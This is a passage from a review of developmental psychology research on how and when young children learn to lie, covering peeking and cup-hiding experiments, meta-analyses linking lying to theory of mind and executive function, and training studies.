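| Talwar and Lee | 3 to 8 | 150 | 82% | 64% | 52% |

Children who peeked lied at almost the same rate in Williams's study and the Polish study, but among all the children tested, lying was more than twice as common in Williams's study. Which rate is more useful depends on the purpose. The rate among peekers shows how often children lie once they have something to hide, while the rate for the whole sample also depends on how many children peeked.

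### Lies that have to fit the evidence

In the peeking task, the experimenter sees nothing that contradicts a child who simply says "no". Evans, Xu and Lee (2011), in *When All Signs Point to You*, changed the task so that peeking left visible evidence. They asked 247 Chinese children aged three to five not to lift a cup to see what was underneath, then left each child alone with it. Any child who lifted the cup spilled its contents onto the table. When the experimenter came back, she asked whether the child had peeked, and then how the contents had got onto the table.

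A child who denies peeking has to explain the mess. "I don't know" is consistent with the denial but does not explain it, and an absurd story would probably make the experimenter more suspicious. A good lie has to give another cause for the mess, such as an elbow knocking the cup over. The researchers call a lie strategic if it fits the physical evidence in this way. They found that children could tell such lies by about four or five, and that the lies grew more sophisticated with age.

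This is earlier than the leakage question would suggest, since most five-year-old liars fail it. There are at least two possible reasons. First, the spilled contents remain in view and the experimenter asks about them directly, so the child knows what needs explaining. With the hidden toy, the child has to notice that an apparently harmless answer would reveal the lie. Second, "What do you think it is?" is also the question that the child has just been answering correctly in the guessing game, and some children may name the toy because they want to win. They have no such reason to give a revealing answer about the cup. Nobody has shown which reason matters more, and the children in the two kinds of study came from different countries.

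In a second experiment, with 252 four-year-olds, children who told strategic lies did better on tests of theory of mind and inhibitory control. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues add that Evans, Xu and Lee found no difference in inhibitory control between four-year-olds who peeked and those who did not. If that is generally true, leaving out the non-peekers is less of a problem at four than at two and a half.

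### What a toddler's "no" may mean

Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011), in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, accept that Polak and Harris ruled out forgetting, but they see another problem with the guitar experiment. One group had been told that touching was allowed, and the other that it was forbidden. A child who answered according to what the adult wanted, without trying to remember what had happened, would say "yes" if touching was allowed and "no" if it was forbidden. Children use "no" to reject things they do not want before they use it to deny facts, so a false "no" may express a wish, like the Sterns' pseudo-lies.

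The Polish children who resisted the toy make a better comparison group, because they had heard the same prohibition as the peekers. Among the children who answered "yes" or "no", 12 of the 37 peekers (32 percent) and 60 of the 125 non-peekers (48 percent) said "no". With groups of this size, the difference could be due to chance, so knowing whether a child of two and a half had peeked did not help much in predicting the answer. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues conclude that the false denials were probably spontaneous rather than deliberate, and suggest that future studies time the answers, since an impulsive "no" should come quickly.

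Ahern and colleagues tested more directly whether young children can knowingly say something false. They taught a game to 158 children aged two and a half to five and a half. A child won a coin by claiming to have a picture of a bird, but most of the pictures were of fish. The experimenter had explained the rule herself, so the children were not trying to fool her. She asked three kinds of question: whether the child won or lost, whether the child had a bird or a fish, and the open question "What do you have?"

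When asked about winning or losing, children under three years and seven months gave the winning answer 67 percent of the time, but a child could do this just by wanting to win. When asked whether they had a bird or a fish, they scored 53 percent, no better than guessing. When they had to come up with the false word themselves, they scored 35 percent. Only one child in this age group answered every question correctly. By about five, children scored around 85 percent on all three kinds of question.

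The youngest children struggled partly because they had a habit of saying "yes". When the experimenter asked if they had a cow, they correctly said "no" only about half the time. But confusion about the game does not explain all of the age difference on the bird-or-fish questions, because the difference remained among children who answered correctly with a real bird in front of them.

The bird game may be harder than lying about a toy, because the child can see the fish while denying it, whereas a child asked about peeking only has to contradict a memory. The game therefore shows that children under three and a half find it difficult to make false statements on demand, but not that no child that young can lie. It also shows that a two-year-old's "no" is weak evidence of a lie. Researchers could get better evidence by asking "Did you keep facing the front?" A child who wanted to deceive the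 experimenter would then have to say "yes", and a reflex "no" would count as a confession. But a child who habitually says "yes" would look like a liar, so researchers would have to compare answers to both forms of the question.

### Primary, secondary and tertiary lies

Talwar and Lee proposed in 2008 that lying develops through three levels, and other researchers often organise their results by these levels. Yeter and colleagues describe the levels as follows. Children begin to tell primary lies at around two, when they deny a misdeed without intending to deceive the listener. Secondary lies appear between three and four, when children understand, or are beginning to understand, that another person can believe something false. They deny the misdeed and try to look honest, but they usually give themselves away under questioning. Tertiary lies appear from between six and eight. Children consider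 what the listener will infer from a lie and keep their later answers consistent with it, which is thought to require an understanding of second-order false belief.

Białecka-Pikul and colleagues give later ages for the same model, with primary lies before four, secondary lies from four to seven, and tertiary lies after seven. They note that Talwar and Lee left open whether primary lies are intentional, and so whether they are lies at all. A child of three and a half who denies peeking could therefore be telling a secondary lie under the earlier ages, but a primary lie, or no lie, under the later ones.

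The change from primary to secondary lies is the best candidate for a real step. In Ahern and colleagues' game, scores on the bird-or-fish questions rose sharply between children aged 40 to 42 months and those aged 43 to 45 months. In Evans and Lee's study, which used different children and a different task, the share of peekers who lied jumped from about a third to nine in ten at the same age, 43 months. The agreement is striking, but it rests on 31 children in one study and a group of ten in the other.

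Even here the change is gradual. Children in Ahern and colleagues' game beat chance on winning and losing a few months before they did on birds and fish, and they could reliably say the false word themselves only a few months after that. The rate of lying in the peeking task also does not stay at 90 percent from 43 months onwards. Talwar and Lee found a rate of 64 percent among children aged three to eight, and the children's promise to tell the truth may explain only part of the difference.

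The move from secondary to tertiary lies looks much more gradual. About 20 percent of the three- and four-year-old liars in the results above avoided giving themselves away, compared with 30 percent of the five-year-olds and half of those aged six and seven. If leakage control arrived as a stage, the rise should be sharper, with most younger children lacking it and most six- and seven-year-olds having it. Talwar, Gordon and Lee found further improvement between six and eleven. The results from the children with the spilled cup fit the model even less well, because some of them fitted their lies to the evidence at four or five, before the age for tertiary lies.

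The smooth rise in the averages across children does not rule out the stages, because each child could learn to control leakage suddenly, but at a different age. Most of the studies tested each child's lying only once, so they cannot show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to test the same children every few months, with new toys and questions so that practice did not explain the improvement.

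The link with second-order false belief is also uncertain. The 2007 and 2008 studies found it, as the model requires. But *Social, cognitive, and social cognitive influences on children's lie-telling*, a thesis from Bilkent University, found that the relation between leakage control and false-belief understanding disappeared after controlling for age. Older children do better on both, so something else that improves with age, such as memory or experience of being questioned, could explain the link.

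The levels are therefore most useful as a rough order. Children first deny things, then deny them deliberately, and then learn to keep the denial believable. The evidence for this order is good, but there is much weaker evidence that the levels are three distinct stages with fixed ages, or that a single new ability makes each one possible.

### How far the results extend

The peeking task gives the child very little reason to lie. The experimenter, a stranger, has told the child not to look at the toy, but she doesn't usually threaten a punishment, and the toy is harmless. A child at home knows which parent gets angry and which questions are traps. The child may lie more as a result, or may have learned that lying to a particular parent is pointless.

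Rates of lying at home and in the laboratory are difficult to compare because a family visit gives a child many opportunities to lie, while the experimenter asks about peeking only once. About two-thirds of the two-year-olds in the home observations by Wilson, Smith and Ross lied at least once, compared with about a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked in the experiment by Evans and Lee. Neither figure measures how likely a two-year-old is to lie on a given occasion at home.

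The task also covers only one kind of lie, in which the child answers a direct question by denying something they did a minute earlier. Parents' records also contain false blame, excuses and boasts, and children might learn these in a different order. Klafka, whose dissertation studies spontaneous lies during more natural interaction, says there is still debate about whether the conventional tasks validly measure a child's ability to manipulate other people's minds.

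Some children also conceal a misdeed without saying anything false. Melis (2010) tested this with three-year-olds and an adult who stayed nearby throughout. Only what the adult could perceive changed. The children disobeyed her more often when she could not see what they were doing, and when she could hear but not see them, they did the forbidden thing quietly. The case of the boy with the living-room curtain lacked this kind of comparison. Melis points out that children can hide an activity without understanding false beliefs, because they need only want the other person not to see or know about it.

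Some children in Evans and Lee's experiment may have tried to hide their peeking before they confessed to it. When the experimenter stood up, 45 of the 52 children who had peeked turned to face the front again before she could see them. Only about 21 children lied when she asked whether they had looked, so at least 24 turned back in time and then admitted it. Evans and Lee took the turning back as a sign that the children knew the rule, but it could also have been an attempt to deceive her without words.

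## Links between lying, theory of mind and self-control

If lying depends on theory of mind and executive function, children who do better on tests of these abilities should lie more often or more convincingly. Individual studies have given mixed results, partly because some tested fewer than a hundred children. In 2021, two teams published meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Both found the expected links, but they were weak.

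### Two meta-analyses

*Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) combined 74 results on theory of mind and 94 on executive function from 47 papers, which covered 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. The average correlation with lying was 0.17 for theory of mind and 0.13 for executive function, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly.

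Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, left out executive function. They combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found an average correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind. This may be higher than Sai and colleagues' figure because Lee and Imuta also included studies of how well children understand lying, as well as whether they lie. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

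How strongly lying is linked to theory of mind and self-control depends on what the child has to do. Lee and Imuta compared understanding lies, telling a lie when prompted, telling one spontaneously, and keeping a lie going. Theory of mind was associated with all four, most strongly with keeping a lie going and most weakly with telling one spontaneously. Sai and colleagues found a similar pattern for executive function, which was linked more weakly to telling the initial lie than to maintaining it.

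Lee and Imuta found that the link between theory of mind and lying did not differ significantly between self-serving and prosocial lies, or between collectivist and individualist cultures. The first result is slightly surprising, because praising an unwanted gift seems to take more thought about another person's mind than denying a misdeed.

The choice of test also matters. Lying was more strongly linked to first-order than to second-order false belief. This fits poorly with the three-level model, in which the most advanced lies require second-order understanding. But the comparison covers every kind of lying, and second-order understanding might matter only for keeping a lie consistent. The choice of executive function test can matter too. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues note that in Evans and Lee's experiment with toddlers, a test of overriding one response with another predicted lying, while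 a test of waiting for a gift did not.

### What a correlation of 0.13 means

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of variance they have in common, where variance is a measure of how much children differ. For executive function, 0.13² = 0.0169, so differences in executive function account for about 1.7 percent of the variance in lying. Theory of mind accounts for 2.9 percent in Sai and colleagues' analysis and 5.3 percent in Lee and Imuta's.

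If both scores follow a normal distribution, then for two children picked at random, the probability that the one with better executive function also lies more is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This is 54 percent for *r* = 0.13 and 57 percent for *r* = 0.23, compared with 50 percent by chance, so a test of executive function could not be used to identify the liars in a class.

An average over thousands of children can still show that these abilities and lying tend to go together, but not that one causes the other. An ability can also be important for lying even if the correlation between them is weak. Every driver has to see the road, but among people who have passed an eyesight test, better eyesight may have little to do with how often they drive. Similarly, once most children in a sample have enough self-control to say "no", the remaining differences in self-control may not affect who says it.

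Zhao and colleagues use this argument to explain why a 2019 study by Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman found that lying was unrelated to either ability. The children were more than four and a half years old on average when the study began, so nearly all of them could probably lie if they wanted to.

Imprecise measurement also weakens correlations. If a test of executive function and a test of lying each have a reliability of 0.5, so that half the variance in scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.26 will appear as 0.13. One answer about peeking is probably a noisy measure of a child's general tendency to lie. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) cites a finding by Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman that children who lied to win something at four tended to do so again at six, but lies to cover up a misdeed were not consistent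 over the two years. If a child's denials vary that much, no test of ability will predict them well.

The link between lying and either theory of mind or executive function can also look stronger than it is because age alone can produce a correlation, and because the two abilities are correlated with each other. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate correlation between executive function and understanding false beliefs. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse.

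This overlap makes it difficult to say how much each ability contributes to lying. Suppose the correlation between theory of mind and executive function is 0.4. Given Sai and colleagues' averages, the correlation between executive function and lying would then fall from 0.13 to about 0.07 among children with the same theory of mind. The correlation between theory of mind and lying would fall from 0.17 to 0.13 among children with the same executive function.

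### Following the same children over time

Researchers can learn more about whether theory of mind and self-control lead to lying, or the reverse, by testing the same children repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each tested children in eastern China three times, about four months apart, using almost the same game. The child hides a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes are closed. The experimenter then asks where it is and always guesses the cup the child indicates. If the guess is wrong, the child keeps the sticker. They play ten times, and both teams count a lie each time the child indicates the empty cup.

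Both teams analysed the results with a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form consists of two equations:

- later lying = *a* × earlier lying + *b* × earlier ability
- later ability = *c* × earlier ability + *d* × earlier lying

The researchers also control for other characteristics, such as age. If *b* is clearly above zero, children with more of the ability went on to lie more than children who had previously lied equally often but had less of the ability. If *d* is above zero, lying predicts later growth in the ability.

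| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children at the start | 97 | 104 |
| Average age at the start | 3 years 10 months | 4 years 6 months |
| Average lies out of 10 in the three sessions | 4.6, 6.2, 8.4 | 4.2, 7.0, 7.0 |
| Test of false belief | One story, pass or fail | Two tasks worth four points in all, plus a second-order task in the last session |
| First false-belief result | 10% passed | Average of 2.9 points out of 4 |
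| Test of inhibitory control | Pressing a key for the direction one fish faces, ignoring the others | A game of Simon Says |
| Controls | Age and verbal ability | Age, verbal ability, sex, siblings, family background and inhibitory control |

In Zhao and colleagues' study, children who understood that different people want different things lied more four months later, with a coefficient of 0.23. Inhibitory control (p = 0.063) and understanding that another person may lack knowledge (p = 0.056) predicted more lying between the second and third sessions, but both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. False-belief understanding and working memory did not predict lying.

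Wang and colleagues found that children who did better on false-belief tests lied more in the next session, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.26 for the two intervals. Earlier lying did not predict later false-belief understanding. The researchers call this the first longitudinal evidence of a causal link.

The two studies disagree less than these summaries suggest. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, the correlation between false-belief understanding in one session and lying in the next was 0.12 for the first interval and 0.13 for the second, after controlling for age and verbal ability. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the correlations without those controls were 0.23 and 0.27. Only Wang and colleagues' correlations are statistically significant, but with about a hundred children in each study, the differences between the two studies could easily be due to chance. A study of this size has less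 than a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.17, the average in Sai and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Age probably matters as well. A test that only 10 percent of children pass cannot distinguish among the other 90 percent, even if some of them are close to understanding false beliefs. The older children in Wang and colleagues' study varied more in their scores on a four-point scale, so those scores distinguished them better.

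Zhao and colleagues' positive results are also less secure than they look. In the first session, 91 percent of the children already understood that people want different things, so the main result depends on how about nine children differed from the rest. The researchers had also examined 42 correlations between lying in one session and the abilities in another. Five were significant, and the path model has exactly five such links, so they appear to have chosen the links after seeing the correlations. About two of the 42 would be significant by chance even if lying and the abilities were unrelated.

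One of the five links goes the other way. Children who lied more in the second session later did worse at saying how a mistaken person would feel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more honest children might have worried about disappointing the experimenter and learned from that. They had not expected this result and say it needs to be replicated.

Wang and colleagues' case has weaknesses too. False-belief scores did not correlate significantly with lying in the same session (0.07, 0.16 and 0.17). It is odd that they predicted lying four months later but not on the same day, although the last two correlations are close to the meta-analytic average. The evidence that lying does not predict later false-belief scores is weaker for the second interval, because the researchers added the harder task to the last session. Even children's earlier false-belief scores did not predict the new total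 in the model, so it would be surprising if lying had predicted it. Children who were better at Simon Says, the self-control task, lied no more than the others in any session.

Some of what was modelled as the development of lying may be children learning how to win stickers, and theory of mind may partly predict how quickly they learn this. Children in Zhao and colleagues' study were about four and a half by their third session, when they lied an average of 8.4 times out of 10. Children in Wang and colleagues' study were the same age in their first session and lied 4.2 times. The groups came from different places, but Zhao and colleagues' group had already played the game twice.

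A cross-lagged model also cannot rule out unmeasured causes, such as how competitive children are or how much practice they get with older siblings. Wang and colleagues controlled for whether a child had siblings, but not for how the siblings played together. Experiments can test causes more directly. In a 2015 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, training in theory of mind led previously honest children to lie in the sticker game.

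### How long a false statement takes

A child's response time may show whether saying something false takes effort. In *The Relation Between Young Children's False Statements and Response Latency, Executive Functioning* (2019), Williams, Ahern and Lyon measured response times in the bird-and-fish game, apparently with the same 158 children that Ahern and colleagues described in 2011.

The children took longer to answer when looking at a fish than at a bird, especially when the experimenter asked "What do you have?" On that question, they also took longer to give false answers than true ones. One would expect this if a child has to hold back the word "fish", which comes to mind first, and say "bird" instead.

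The result was different for questions about winning and losing, where older children took longer to answer falsely but younger children did not. Williams and colleagues infer that the younger children were answering impulsively, based on what they wanted. A child who says "I win" because they want to win has no true answer to hold back. This supports the suspicion that some early false statements are wishes rather than lies, though it does not show that any particular denial in the peeking task is a wish.

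Williams and colleagues tested whether children with better inhibitory control were better at the game, as they should be if holding back the truth takes effort. They used the day–night Stroop task, in which the child must say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Scores were unrelated to children's false statements. But children who were better at labelling other statements as true or not true were also better at making false ones.

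Several things could explain the missing link. The Stroop task may have been too hard for the youngest children. Vendetti (2015) describes it as a test for ages three to seven, but the youngest child in the bird game was two years and seven months old. The game may also have made self-control less important, because the experimenter repeatedly told the children what to say and rewarded them for saying it. A child who denies a misdeed has to think of the lie without this help.

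The response times and the Stroop result are compatible, because lying can take every child some effort even if the children who do best on a Stroop task are not the best liars. Many studies find that adults, too, are slower to lie than to tell the truth, but differences in executive function do not reliably predict who lies convincingly.

Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, asked 400 Polish adults to argue for their real opinion on a topic on one occasion and for the opposite opinion on another, both aloud and in writing. Other people judged whether each statement was sincere. Scores on tests of working memory, inhibition and switching between tasks were unrelated to how convincing the lies were. Only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, made a difference, and only when people spoke without preparation. Adults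 who can already hold back the truth may differ more in how quickly they can make up a good story.

### Lying before passing a false-belief test

Lying seems to require some understanding of false beliefs, yet many children lie before they can pass a test like Maxi's. In Zhao and colleagues' first session, only about ten of the 97 children passed the false-belief test. If these ten had lied every time and the others never had, the average would have been about one lie in ten chances. The actual average was 4.6, so many children who failed the test must have misled the experimenter.

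Most of these children pointed to the empty cup nearly every time or hardly ever, rather than at random. Their scores were spread almost as widely as the scale allows, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Random pointing would also give an average of about five, but the standard deviation would be only 1.6, with most children scoring between three and seven.

The children may have learned to indicate the empty cup without thinking about beliefs. Perner suggests that toddlers' early denials repeat words that have got them out of trouble, and children in this game could similarly be repeating a move that has won them a sticker. The first turn is the most informative, because the child has not yet won anything this way, but Zhao and colleagues report only the totals.

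Ahern and colleagues suggest that early denials about peeking may also be wishes. They think this is more likely when a "yes" or "no" is enough and the truth is no longer visible, so they predict that fewer children would lie if peeking meant opening a window that could not be closed again. In the experiment with the spilled cup, some four- and five-year-olds lied with the mess in front of them, so any effect of visible evidence would probably be smaller in older children.

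Alternatively, children may first lie with a simpler understanding of minds. In the sticker game, they may only need to realise that the experimenter wants the sticker and did not see where it went. Zhao and colleagues cite two peeking studies in which understanding another person's ignorance was important for lying between the ages of two and a half and three, when few children pass false-belief tests.

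In Zhao and colleagues' first session, 91 percent of the children understood that people can want different things, 79 percent that they can hold different beliefs, and 33 percent that someone else may lack knowledge. This order fits the idea that simpler forms of understanding come first. But some children must have lied without passing the knowledge test, because even if every child who passed it had lied every time, the average would have been only 3.3 lies, which is below the actual average. These children may have had an understanding that the test missed, or relied only on knowing that the experimenter wanted the sticker.

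Klafka provides better evidence that children take account of a listener's knowledge. In her studies, children lied selectively at three but not at two, and at four they adapted their lies to what the listener knew. A fixed habit of saying "no" or indicating the empty cup would not produce that adjustment. Three-year-olds could lie to benefit someone else but had trouble talking about their lies. She also found that spontaneous lying was related to understanding false beliefs, and she treats children's spontaneous use of other people's perspectives as a likely beginning of theory of mind.

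The strongest claim is that children keep track of other people's false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Psychologists call this implicit belief tracking and usually test for it by measuring where or how long a child looks. UC Merced's *Kids Under 2 Can Spy Deception in Others, Study Shows* (2015) describes experiments by the psychologist Rose Scott with children of about a year and a half. The children watched someone steal a rattling toy while its owner was out of the room and leave a silent one in its place. The replacement could fool the owner only if it looked the same as the stolen toy. The children looked longer when it looked different, and Scott concluded that they had expected the thief to choose a toy that would fool the owner.

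A longer look shows that a child noticed a difference, but not why it held the child's attention. The children may have expected the thief to deceive the owner, or they may have found the mismatched toy more interesting. Researchers can use comparison conditions to rule out particular alternatives, but looking times are less direct evidence of what a child believes than an answer is.

If three-year-olds already track beliefs, something else must explain why they fail Maxi's test. On the processing-load account, they understand that Maxi is mistaken but cannot also interpret the question, hold the story in mind and avoid naming the place where the chocolate really is. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes earlier work in which adults were worse at anticipating what a mistaken person would do while performing a second task. It reports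 that extra demands also affected three-year-olds, in a task that did not ask them directly about the mistaken person's belief.

Wellman and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation, but they analysed tests in which children answer questions, so infants could still have a more limited ability that appears only in their looking behaviour.

The infant evidence is now in dispute because other laboratories have often failed to replicate several of the best-known experiments on implicit belief tracking, particularly those that measure where children look before a mistaken person acts. Infants may still be able to track beliefs, and not all of the failures concern experiments like Scott's. But researchers cannot reliably detect this ability, so it is unsafe to use it to explain two-year-olds' lies.

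Implicit tracking would also not explain when children start to lie. If children understand at a year and a half how a thief can fool an owner, they still need about two more years before they can reliably lie by saying "bird" while looking at a fish. Processing demands might explain the delay. If so, children with better executive function should start lying noticeably earlier. Researchers could test this by measuring the same children's looking at a year and a half, their executive function at two, and their lies every few months after that.

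## Experiments in which children learn to deceive

Tests given months apart can show that a child has started to lie, but not how the child learned to. To observe the learning, researchers have children repeatedly play a game in which they can win a treat only by misleading an opponent. In the best-known early experiment, most of the three-year-olds did not change their approach even though they kept losing.

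### The windows task

The psychologist James Russell and three colleagues introduced the windows task in 1991, partly because they suspected that false-belief stories like Maxi's depend too much on language. Goushiki describes the procedure in *Understanding Mental-State and Executive Function in Deception*. A child and an adult opponent sit facing each other with two closed boxes on the table. An experimenter puts a chocolate in one box without letting either see which, and the child points to a box. If the chocolate is in that box, the opponent gets it. Otherwise, the child does.

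In the first 15 rounds, the child can only guess. For the next 20, the experimenter uses boxes with a window on the child's side, so only the child can see the chocolate. The rules stay the same, and the child can now win every time by pointing to the empty box.

In the first round with windows, more four-year-olds than three-year-olds pointed to the empty box. Of the 17 three-year-olds, 11 pointed to the chocolate and lost it in all 20 rounds. A child pointing at random would do this about once in a million attempts, so something must have drawn these children to the box with the chocolate. They had also had plenty of feedback, since in the first 15 rounds, when they were guessing, each had probably won about seven chocolates by pointing to a box that turned out to be empty.

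There were two main explanations for why three-year-olds pointed to the chocolate. They might not understand that pointing to the empty box could give the opponent a false belief, or they might understand this but be unable to stop themselves.

Sodian (1991) favoured the first. In two experiments, children under about three and a half consistently failed to point a competitor to the wrong place, even when conditions made it easy. They might not have understood that they were competing, or not have cared about the prize. So in a third experiment she compared deceptive pointing and lying with "sabotage", in which the child could physically stop the competitor from getting the prize. Children of three and four found sabotage easier, so they evidently knew they were competing and wanted to win. According to Goushiki, the psychologist Joan Peskin examined the same two possibilities in a 1992 study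 of how children conceal information.

Sodian took the gap between sabotage and deception as evidence that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief, but the gap fits the other explanation nearly as well. A child can block a competitor while still attending to the place where the treat is, but has to direct attention somewhere else to deceive one.

Russell's group favoured the second explanation and tested it in 1994 by removing the opponent. The child now pointed for the experimenter, who already knew where the chocolate was. Three-year-olds did no better than they had with an opponent, which suggests that the difficulty did not come from thinking about the opponent's mind. In another experiment the boxes had no windows, and the experimenter whispered the chocolate's location to the child. Three-year-olds still did badly against an opponent, so seeing the chocolate did not fully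 explain their difficulty. Without an opponent, even four-year-olds struggled in this version, perhaps because it is odd to point out the wrong box to the person who has just told you which one is right. Goushiki argues that these results do not establish that poor self-control caused the children's difficulty.

The failure may also be less general than it first seemed. Samuels, Brooks and Frye (1996), in *Strategic game playing in children through the windows task*, tested five versions of the task, four with modified instructions and one with the original wording, and children did well in all five. In a second experiment the researchers tried to copy the original conditions exactly, and children again had little difficulty. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The original study tested only 17 three-year-olds, but if most children find the task easy, chance alone is unlikely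 to explain why 11 of them kept failing.

Samuels and colleagues also found no relation between success in the game and scores on theory-of-mind tests, though Russell's group had found one in 1991. Goushiki points out that researchers found a link with false-belief tests in several experiments where three-year-olds did badly at deceiving, but not in those where they did well. This may be partly because scores show little about how children differ when nearly all of them win a game or fail a test.

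Simpson, Riggs and Simon (2004), in *What makes the windows task difficult for young children*, proposed a third explanation, that the task is hard because nobody tells children to point to the empty box and they have to work out that rule before following it. They gave 40 children aged three and a half the standard task, a version that required only following the rule, and two versions of the day–night task. The children had little trouble following a rule but did have trouble working one out. This is hard to reconcile with the bird-and-fish game, in which children of about this age often failed to say the false word even though the experimenter had told them what to do, but pointing to the wrong box may be easier than saying the wrong word.

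Whether children respond by pointing also matters. In *The automated windows task*, Russell, Hala and Hill (2003) built a version with a button beneath each box. Three-year-olds did as well as four-year-olds on the first test round, although the age difference over all the rounds remained. The researchers think the button helped because pressing it, unlike pointing, is not a way of referring to a place. By the age of three, children have spent about two years pointing at things to show people where they are, and in the windows task this habit makes them lose the chocolate.

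### A hundred chances to deceive

Twenty rounds in one sitting may be too few. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days*, Ding and colleagues (2018) gave younger children 100 rounds, ten a day on ten consecutive days. The children were 34.7 months old on average, just under three years. Psychologists call this a microgenetic method, which means observing the same child often enough during a period of change to see the change happen.

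The children played a two-cup hiding game much like the one in the longitudinal studies, but for treats. The adult always chose the cup the child indicated, no matter how often the child had misled her. If the child didn't win the treat, the adult did.

A child who always tells the truth therefore wins nothing, in one session or in all ten. A child who indicates a cup at random wins about five treats a day and 50 altogether, and one who always deceives wins all 100. To see how much depends on the adult's trust, suppose the child indicates the empty cup in a share *d* of the rounds, and the adult picks the cup the child did not indicate in a share *s* of them. If neither can predict the other, the child's chance of winning a round is

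*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)*s*

In the experiment, *s* is zero, so the chance is *d*, and each extra deception earns one more treat. The table shows the average number of treats a child would win in ten rounds against this adult and two imaginary ones.

| What the child does | Adult always believes the child | Adult believes the child half the time | Adult always picks the other cup |
|---|---|---|---|
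| Always tells the truth | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Indicates a cup at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always deceives | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A suspicious opponent can predict a child who always lies as easily as one who never does. PsyPost describes a similar pointing game in which children older than seven mostly deceived but occasionally told the truth, so that the experimenter would not always choose the other box. Children in the ten-day game don't need to do this, because the same response wins every round.

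Even so, most of the children began by losing every time, as Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, recounts in Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie*. They would have won more often by choosing at random. Most discovered how to deceive within the next few sessions and then did so consistently. Some worked it out on the first day, while others were still losing on the tenth.

As with leakage control, a group average could hide sudden changes in individual children. If ten children each switched from losing every round to winning every round, one child per day, the group's average would rise by one treat a day, as if everyone were learning gradually. Heyman's description suggests that the children in the experiment did change quite abruptly and at different times.

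Children with better theory of mind and executive function discovered deception sooner. In the meta-analyses, both abilities were only weakly linked to lying, but most of the children in them could probably already lie. The abilities may matter more while a child is still working out how to lie. They may also help a child work out the rules of any new game, in which case the result is only weak evidence about deception in particular.

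Reward can strengthen only behavior that has already occurred, both in children and in language models that developers train by reward. An honest child has to indicate the wrong cup at least once, by accident or out of curiosity, before getting a treat for it. If a child does this in one round out of 50 on average, the chance of doing it at least once is 33 percent in 20 rounds and 87 percent in 100.

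Accidental wins cannot be the whole explanation, because the children in the windows task had already won chocolates by guessing and many still failed. They may not have connected those wins with the later rounds, in which they could see where the chocolate was. Children can also learn from losing, since a child who notices that the adult always looks where the child points could work out how to win before getting any treats.

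The children aged only ten days during the experiment, too little for ordinary development to explain the change. Heyman says that most children first figure out how to deceive at around three and a half, about half a year later than these children did. It is less clear whether these children needed the treats, the repeated question or the adult's unfailing trust.

Researchers often choose older children for games like this. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* describes a hide-and-seek experiment with four- and five-year-olds. The researchers chose these ages because three-year-olds in earlier lying tasks had scored close to the minimum and six-year-olds close to the maximum. The ten-day results suggest that three-year-olds' low scores depend partly on how many rounds they have played.

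### Teaching children about other minds

Children with better theory of mind learned to deceive faster, but this does not show that theory of mind was the cause. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) tested whether it was by teaching theory of mind to children who did not yet deceive.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, each child in the cup game picked a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten candies. The researchers selected 42 children of about three who told the truth in all ten rounds. A child pointing to cups at random would do that about once in a thousand sessions, so the group probably contained very few children who were merely confused.

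The researchers then randomly assigned the children to one of two kinds of lesson, with six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about mental states. In one exercise, an adult showed the child a pencil box and asked what was in it. After the child found out that it didn't contain pencils, the adult asked what other people would think was inside. The control group worked on quantities and other physical concepts.

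Children who had the lessons about minds improved on theory-of-mind tests, and the control group did not. The children who had the lessons also deceived the adult more than the control group did when they played the cup game again, and this difference lasted for more than a month.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that Ding's team repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training. Both the trained and the control children lied more as the days went by, though the trained children lied more throughout. The control children had learned nothing new about minds, so they seem to have learned to lie by playing the game, like the children in the ten-day experiment. The training gave children a head start, but they could learn to lie without it.

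Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of a cause than any correlation, because competitive children, or children with older siblings, were equally likely to end up in either group. But according to the publisher's summary, the experiment does not show which part of the training worked. A child who knows what is really in the pencil box has to hold that back to answer "pencils", so the question gives practice in self-control as well as in understanding beliefs. An adult who shows a child a trick box may also give the impression that fooling people is allowed, and permission can affect whether children lie.

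The experiment was also small, with about 21 children in each group. At that size, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large for six short lessons. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so it is safer to conclude that the training increased lying than to say by how much.

Learning to deceive may in turn improve children's theory of mind and executive function. Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits* describes another 2018 experiment by Ding and colleagues, also with 42 children who showed no ability to deceive at first. For four days, all the children, who were about 40 months old, played a game in which they hid a treat such as popcorn in one hand and an adult chose the hand they indicated. The researchers taught half of the children how to deceive the adult.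 These children quickly learned to do so and then improved on tests of theory of mind and executive function, while the control group did not.

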